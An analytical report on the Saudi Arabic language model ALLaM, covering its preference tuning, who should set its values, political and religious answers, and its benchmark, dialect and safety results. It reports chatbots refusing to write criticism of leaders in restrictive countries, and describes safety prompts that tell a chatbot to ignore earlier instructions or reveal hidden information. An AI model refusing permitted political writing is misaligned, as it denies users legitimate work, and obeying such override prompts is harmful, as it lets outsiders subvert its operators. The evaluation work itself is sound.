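Neither version compares a model before and after DPO. The closest comparison is between the 13B model fine-tuned on the second version of Ultra-Instinct and the finished 13B instruct model. Their ArabicMMLU scores were nearly the same, at 68.5 and 68.1. The finished model scored 1.9 points higher on ACVA and 1.5 points lower on English MMLU. These differences might be due to preference training, but Bari and colleagues do not confirm that the first model had no preference training or that the finished model was built from it.

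One of the main claims in the abstract is that "extensive alignment with human preferences" can make a model outperform larger ones with poorer alignment. ALLaM does beat some larger models, but those models also differ from it in their training text, tokenizers and fine-tuning data. The claim is weaker without a test before and after DPO to show how much the preference data contributed.

### Who should decide

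Arab institutions have a strong case for taking part in tuning, because every tuned model reflects someone's judgements. If none take part, American and Chinese companies will make the choices for Arabic speakers, often with little knowledge of the region or of Islam. A national institution has the money to hire native speakers and consult local experts.

The case for letting one country's institution make these decisions for all Arabic speakers is weaker. SDAIA answers to a single government, while Arabic speakers live in more than 20 countries and include Muslims of different schools, Christians and people of no religion. HUMAIN's *Powering the Next Generation of AI* advertises the company's chatbot as both "built in Saudi Arabia by Saudis" and "built for Arabic speakers everywhere". A Saudi, a Tunisian and a Lebanese user may want quite different answers to a question about women's rights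 or the role of religion in law. One model for all of them could reduce differences within the region, a version of the homogenization that Bari and colleagues set out to prevent.

The Saudi state also has positions on religion and human rights, two of the topics in the preference data. Employees of a state body may hesitate to approve an answer that criticizes their government. Publishing the guidelines and a sample of the answers would let outsiders check whether they slanted the data.

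HUMAIN's newer model, humain-m3, builds on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. It has had further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic content, according to Liu (2026) in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, but it may still retain choices that MiniMax made.

### Political and religious questions

When HUMAIN launched HUMAIN Chat, Gizmodo relayed a suggestion from Bloomberg that the chatbot might comply with censorship requests from the Saudi government, because SDAIA had started the project. The suggestion was based on the chatbot's origins, not on a test of its answers. Bari and colleagues write in both versions of their paper that ALLaM's output "should not be considered a statement from ALLaM's creators", but this disclaimer does not explain how the model should handle political questions.

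If ALLaM refused to criticize Saudi leaders, that alone would not prove state interference, since other chatbots also refuse. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026) summarizes a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The study found that major chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude, were more likely to refuse to write criticism of leaders in restrictive countries such as China and Saudi Arabia. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that when models advised against protesting in such countries, they often cited safety and legal risks rather than support for the government. The Board considers the causes unclear.

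To test ALLaM fairly, researchers would therefore ask it and other models the same questions about several governments. They could run this test on the downloadable 7B model. With HUMAIN Chat, they could not easily tell whether a refusal came from the 34B model or from a filter the company had added to the service.

HUMAIN Chat scored 4.54 out of 5 for safety in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. Three AI models graded its answers to 23 prompts, each run five times. The prompts also covered dialects, reasoning, factual knowledge and creative writing, so only a few can have concerned safety. A high safety score is also weak evidence of political openness, because a grading model may count a refusal to discuss a ruler as safe.

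Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, tested the 7B ALLaM model and five others on Islamic rulings, mostly about worship. They took 120 questions from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law and asked the models, in Arabic and English, for the position of each of the four main Sunni schools. The schools can disagree. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent, while the Maliki and Hanafi schools do not.

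| School | English: fully correct | English: fully wrong | Arabic: fully correct | Arabic: fully wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maliki | 22% | 45% | 7% | 50% |
| Hanafi | 27% | 36% | 11% | 44% |
| Shafi'i | 21% | 42% | 11% | 39% |
| Hanbali | 26% | 38% | 7% | 50% |
| Average | 24% | 40% | 9% | 46% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Every model did worse in Arabic than in English, but ALLaM's 9% is especially low for a model built for Arabic. GPT-4o and Fanar, a 9B Arabic model from Qatar, both reached 28%. ALLaM showed no clear preference for the Hanbali school, which is dominant in Saudi Arabia. Its main problem in this test was a lack of accurate knowledge.

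The percentages are less certain than the ranking. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, and its agreement with human graders in Arabic was barely high enough to support tentative conclusions. GPT-4o could also grade an answer as only partly correct because it included extra relevant information. One of the researchers works at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, where Fanar was developed.

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would answer "I don't know", but only on the three that had scored best, which excluded ALLaM. Given the stricter of two warnings against mistakes, Fanar declined to answer 84% of the Arabic questions and GPT-4o declined 38%. For a model that gets nearly half of such questions completely wrong in Arabic, answering "I don't know" may matter more to users than a few extra points of accuracy.

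## What the tests show

Nearly all of ALLaM's published scores come from NCAI's own tests, mostly multiple-choice exams. The models did well on Arabic exams in 2024, though not quite as well as their makers claimed. The few outside tests since then have had less favorable results.

### The Arabic exams

Bari and colleagues used eight Arabic tests:

- ArabicMMLU has questions written in Arabic, from school exams in several Arab countries.
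- Translated MMLU is an Arabic translation of the English MMLU exam questions.
- Arabic Exams has high-school questions in various subjects.
- ETEC has 1,891 questions from exams set by Saudi Arabia's Education and Training Evaluation Commission. NCAI compiled it.
- ACVA has true-or-false statements about Arab culture and values, so guessing gives about 50%.
- AraTruthfulQA has 541 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. NCAI adapted 285 of them from an English test, and its staff put together the other 256 to suit the region.
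- AraSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text.
- AraMath has 600 mathematics problems.

The table shows 2024 results, in percent, for the largest instruct model tested from each family.

| Test | ALLaM 70B | Llama-2 70B | Jais 30B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 75.92 | 40.77 | 62.37 | 36.27 | 71.51 |
| Translated MMLU | 62.23 | 32.86 | 30.15 | 60.11 | 66.18 |
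| Arabic Exams | 58.47 | 28.68 | 51.21 | 58.47 | 58.66 |
| ETEC | 78.38 | 30.60 | 38.53 | 71.41 | 75.16 |
| ACVA | 79.01 | 59.49 | 70.05 | 80.26 | 79.98 |
| AraTruthfulQA | 38.40 | 32.30 | 37.30 | 37.70 | 47.70 |
| AraSwag | 57.91 | 30.72 | 88.37 | 45.75 | 51.90 |
| AraMath | 56.80 | 25.50 | 32.50 | 59.70 | 61.70 |

Among the models in the 2024 report's main results table, ALLaM 70B has the best score on five of the eight tests, as Bari and colleagues claim. The five are ArabicMMLU, translated MMLU, Arabic Exams (where it ties with Llama-3), ETEC and AraTruthfulQA. The team left Qwen2 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, out of that table and put its scores in the appendix. Qwen2 beats ALLaM on three of the five tests, by 9 points on AraTruthfulQA, 4 on translated MMLU and a negligible 0.2 on Arabic Exams.

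In the 2024 report's appendix, ALLaM 70B leads all the other models only on ArabicMMLU and ETEC, by 4.4 and 3.2 points. Both consist of exams written for Arab students, while translated MMLU and about half of AraTruthfulQA began as English questions.

The conference version repeats the claim about five tests, although its new 34B model narrowly beats the 70B on ArabicMMLU (75.98) and Arabic Exams (58.66). In that version's main table, the 70B leads on only three tests.

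Both abstracts also claim state-of-the-art results on ACVA. In the 2024 report, the best ALLaM score was 80.33, from the adapted 7B model. This was slightly below Qwen1.5 72B, at 80.49, and Command R+, a 104B model from the Canadian company Cohere, at 80.37. In the conference version, the 34B ALLaM model scored 81.00, about half a point above Qwen1.5 72B, which supports the claim.

ALLaM 7B outscored ALLaM 70B on ACVA, and Qwen2 7B reached 79.3, so the benchmark barely separates strong models from weaker ones. A high score also doesn't guarantee detailed religious knowledge, since a 7B ALLaM model made many errors on Islamic rulings.

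### A doubtful score for Llama-3

Llama-3 70B's ArabicMMLU score of 36.27 is almost certainly wrong. The much smaller Llama-3 8B scored 53.98, and the 70B model scored 60.11 on translated MMLU and 71.41 on ETEC. The team ran ArabicMMLU with code from the test's creators and used different software for the other Arabic tests, so a fault in the ArabicMMLU setup would not have affected the other scores. The Llama-3 70B base model has a similarly low ArabicMMLU score, 36.67, and the conference version of the report repeats both figures.

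ALLaM would probably still rank first on ArabicMMLU if Llama-3 70B's score were corrected, since it also beats Llama-3 on ETEC. But its 40-point lead over Llama-3 would shrink, perhaps to about the 7-point gap on ETEC.

In English, ALLaM 70B usually came second to Llama-3 70B in the main table. Bari and colleagues highlight its performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MMLU-Pro was released after they had finished training, so its questions are less likely to have leaked into the training data. ALLaM trailed Llama-3 by 11 points on MMLU-Pro (48.61 to 59.52) and by only 3 on MMLU.

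### Where the gains came from

Much of ALLaM's improvement on ArabicMMLU appeared after pretraining, during tuning.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B (adapted) | 41.52 | 66.90 | +25.4 |
| ALLaM 7B (from scratch) | 44.45 | 69.16 | +24.7 |
| ALLaM 13B | 51.48 | 68.11 | +16.6 |
| ALLaM 70B | 59.21 | 75.92 | +16.7 |
| Jais 30B | 45.19 | 62.37 | +17.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 44.79 | 40.77 | −4.0 |
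| Qwen2 72B | 69.94 | 71.51 | +1.6 |

The adapted 7B model started from Llama-2 7B, which scored 33.61. Continued pretraining added about 8 points, and tuning added another 25. Before tuning, Qwen2 72B scored more than 10 points higher than ALLaM 70B.

One possible explanation is that tuning taught the models how to take a test. A base model may know a fact but fail to pick the matching option. The scores partly support this. On ArabicMMLU, translated MMLU and ETEC, the team gave the models no worked examples, and ALLaM 70B gained between 13 and 22 points from tuning. On Arabic Exams, where five worked examples came before each question, it gained less than 5 points. But on AraMath, which also came with five examples, it gained 18.

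The tuning data may also have resembled the exams. It covered school subjects such as history, religion and Arabic linguistics, and practice questions would have taught the models both facts and exam style. Bari and colleagues do not report searching the data for test questions. They say the training team had no access to ETEC, yet the adapted 7B model's score on it rose from 36.58 to 62.95. The lack of access makes direct copying less likely, but the data could still have included similar questions from past Saudi exams. Jais 30B's score on AraSwag rose from 53.86 to 88.37 after tuning, which is such a large jump that its developers probably tuned it on similar material.

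Pretraining may have contributed more than it appears to from the table, because tuning can bring out knowledge that a model already has. The team could have tested this by tuning the original Llama-2 on the same instructions and comparing the result with ALLaM, but it reports no such experiment.

In the conference version, Bari and colleagues feature instruct models in their main results because users interact with those models and because many developers now include instruction data in pretraining, which makes base models hard to compare. For example, on GSM8K, a set of English school mathematics problems, Qwen2 7B scored about 78% both before and after tuning, while the ALLaM 7B trained from scratch rose from 16% to 54%. The researchers suspect that Qwen2's pretraining already included instruction data, as their own 34B model's did.

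The instruct models' scores are the right ones for choosing a chatbot, but they are a poor guide to how well continued pretraining worked, which is the paper's main subject.

### Conversations and human judges

MT-Bench tests longer answers. It has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 10. NCAI made an Arabic version by having GPT-4 translate the questions and then people adapt them to Arab culture. ALLaM 70B averaged 8.19 in Arabic, just ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 8.12 and Command R+ at 7.97. ALLaM 13B scored 7.57 and Jais 30B scored 6.28. In English, GPT-3.5 Turbo led ALLaM 70B by 7.55 to 7.44.

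A lead of 0.07 on only 80 questions is effectively a tie. GPT-3.5 was also no longer OpenAI's best model, and the team published no MT-Bench scores for GPT-4, Llama-3 or Qwen2. Bari and colleagues warn that MT-Bench questions have probably leaked into training data.

For the human comparison, NCAI wrote 70 two-turn questions in Arabic, ten for each of seven subjects. The team entered the 13B model, not the larger 70B.

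| Opponent | ALLaM 13B won | ALLaM 13B lost | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.1% | 39.3% | 40.7% | 7.9% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 38.6% | 34.3% | 18.6% | 8.6% |
| Jais 30B | 33.6% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 23.6% |
| Command R (35B) | 43.6% | 17.9% | 27.1% | 11.4% |

The team also ranked the models using Elo ratings, which come from chess and score players by their results against one another. GPT-4 came first and ALLaM 13B second, about level with Command R+. ALLaM won more often than it lost against every opponent except GPT-4, although Bari and colleagues write that its win rate was always higher than its loss rate.

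The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 140, so the raters apparently judged each turn separately. ALLaM beat Command R+ 54 times and lost 48 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It beat Jais by a wider margin, 47 to 35, but that is still inconclusive. Only its 61–25 win over Command R and its 55–17 loss to GPT-4 are clear. Command R+ is eight times the size of the 13B ALLaM model, so matching it was still a good result, although the raters appear to have been NCAI's own staff.

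### Known failures

The conference version lists problems that people found while testing the models:

- Some versions repeated themselves or wrote too much. A temperature of 0.6 gave the most balanced answers.
- When translating, the models sometimes copied the instruction into the translation or summarized the text instead.
- They sometimes gave several translations or summaries when the user wanted one.
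- They ignored length limits. A summary could exceed the requested 100 words, or even be longer than the original text.
- They often made mistakes when correcting Arabic punctuation, grammar and diacritics, the marks that show short vowels and other details of pronunciation.

Bari and colleagues do not say how often these failures occurred. The trouble with proofreading is the most surprising in a model built for Arabic, but *AraLingBench* (2025) reports that many models with high scores on general tests still struggled with grammar and morphology (how words are formed). It tested more than 30 models on grammar, morphology, spelling, syntax and reading comprehension. Summarization and translation also need tests of their own, and both are among the 78 tasks in *BALSAM* (2025), a collection of Arabic tests with 52,000 examples.

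Multiple-choice scores can also be fragile, as Bari and colleagues themselves warn. They cite a 2024 paper by Alzahrani and colleagues, all of whom also worked on ALLaM. That paper showed that small changes, such as reordering the answers, could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking. ALLaM's leads of 3 or 4 points over Qwen2 therefore need confirmation with other versions of the questions.

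### Outside tests of dialect and safety

Exams in Modern Standard Arabic are a poor guide to how a model handles everyday speech. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a study by the Riyadh researcher Omer Nacar, gave HUMAIN Chat 4.54 out of 5 for safety and also covers five dialects. Three AI models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did the grading. Their average scores were 4.92 for both creative writing and prompts that mixed languages or scripts, 4.64 for reasoning and 4.21 for dialect.

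The dialect score of 4.21 is hard to trust. Nacar also reports overall scores of about 3.8 for the Najdi and Hijazi dialects of Saudi Arabia and for Egyptian, 3.3 for Moroccan and 2.73 for Levantine, and no average of those can be that high. The graders gave the Saudi and Egyptian answers full marks for using the right dialect, but Nacar's examples suggest that they did not always use it. The chatbot was better at interpreting the dialects than at writing in them. When asked in Najdi about the weather in Riyadh, it often replied in English. It answered a Hijazi question about news in Jeddah with a formal bulletin in Modern Standard Arabic, and often answered a casual Egyptian greeting with a stock self-introduction.

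The safety result is also weak evidence. Prompts designed to override the model's instructions, get around its safeguards or extract hidden information all scored exactly 4.20. One prompt told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and write a random secret password. The chatbot refused, and Nacar counts this as a success, although making up a random password is harmless. The study tested no other chatbots, so it cannot show whether ALLaM is safer or better than its competitors.

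Barmandah (2025), in *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, compared several models by asking them to write in Saudi dialect and using a separate AI classifier to label the answers. The classifier had no Saudi category, so Barmandah counted answers labelled as Gulf Arabic.

| Model | Answers labelled Gulf Arabic |
|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B after dialect training | 84.21% |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | 67.94% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.55% |
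| Falcon 7B | 55.62% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 50.12% |
| ALLaM 7B as released | 47.97% |
| Jais 13B | 28.83% |

The classifier labeled the released ALLaM model's answers as Gulf Arabic less often than those of Meta's Llama. Barmandah then trained ALLaM on examples from an AI-generated set of 5,466, half in Hijazi and half in Najdi, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The best version raised the share of answers labeled Gulf Arabic to 84.21%, so a modest amount of data seems to fix much of the problem, though its answers also became much more alike.

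Native Saudi speakers gave lower scores than the classifier did. They rated the improved ALLaM at 68.83% for dialect and Llama-3.1 at 28.17%, on a scale where the lowest possible rating is 20%. This suggests that the classifier's score for Llama was too high. The speakers did not rate the original ALLaM, so it may not actually be worse than Llama at Saudi dialect. Barmandah kept the training data and the new weights private, which makes the improvement hard to check.

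Dialect tests have since become more common. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of Arabic tests, cites Absher, which measures how well models understand Saudi dialects.

### Where ALLaM stands in 2026

Early Arabic leaderboards often covered a single test and came from that test's own creators, as Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025) explains. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), a broader leaderboard from Stanford, combined seven tests, including ArabicMMLU and a human translation of MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B was the best model with downloadable weights, averaging 0.786 out of 1. Downloadable models built specifically for Arabic did worse than general ones, and Mai and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models' age may be the reason. The team later found a bug that had removed the reading passages from some ArabicMMLU questions, but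 fixing it changed the scores only slightly.

The follow-up in May 2026, *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026), included ALLaM by name and tested business writing, finance and law. Among models with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best average for a general model, 0.738, and the Arabic-specific ones, including ALLaM, again scored lower. The highest score overall, 0.826, went to a model from Arabic.AI, which helped build both leaderboards. The legal questions concerned the United Arab Emirates, and the finance questions were translated from English textbooks, so knowledge of Saudi Arabia would not have helped with either.

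Mai and colleagues listed ALLaM among models with downloadable weights, so they presumably tested the 7B. The 34B and 70B would probably do better, but they are unlikely to match the best general models of 2026. ALLaM 70B was about as good as Qwen2 in 2024, and Alibaba has since released Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The gap may also be wider than the two leaderboards show, because both turned off the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models use.

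A Saudi model would have the best chance of competing on local knowledge. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) describes 31 prompts in Saudi dialect that require lived experience of the country rather than facts from a textbook or a web search. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 made 466 errors in total, or nearly four per answer if each model answered each prompt once. The researchers did not test ALLaM, so whether it would do better is unknown.
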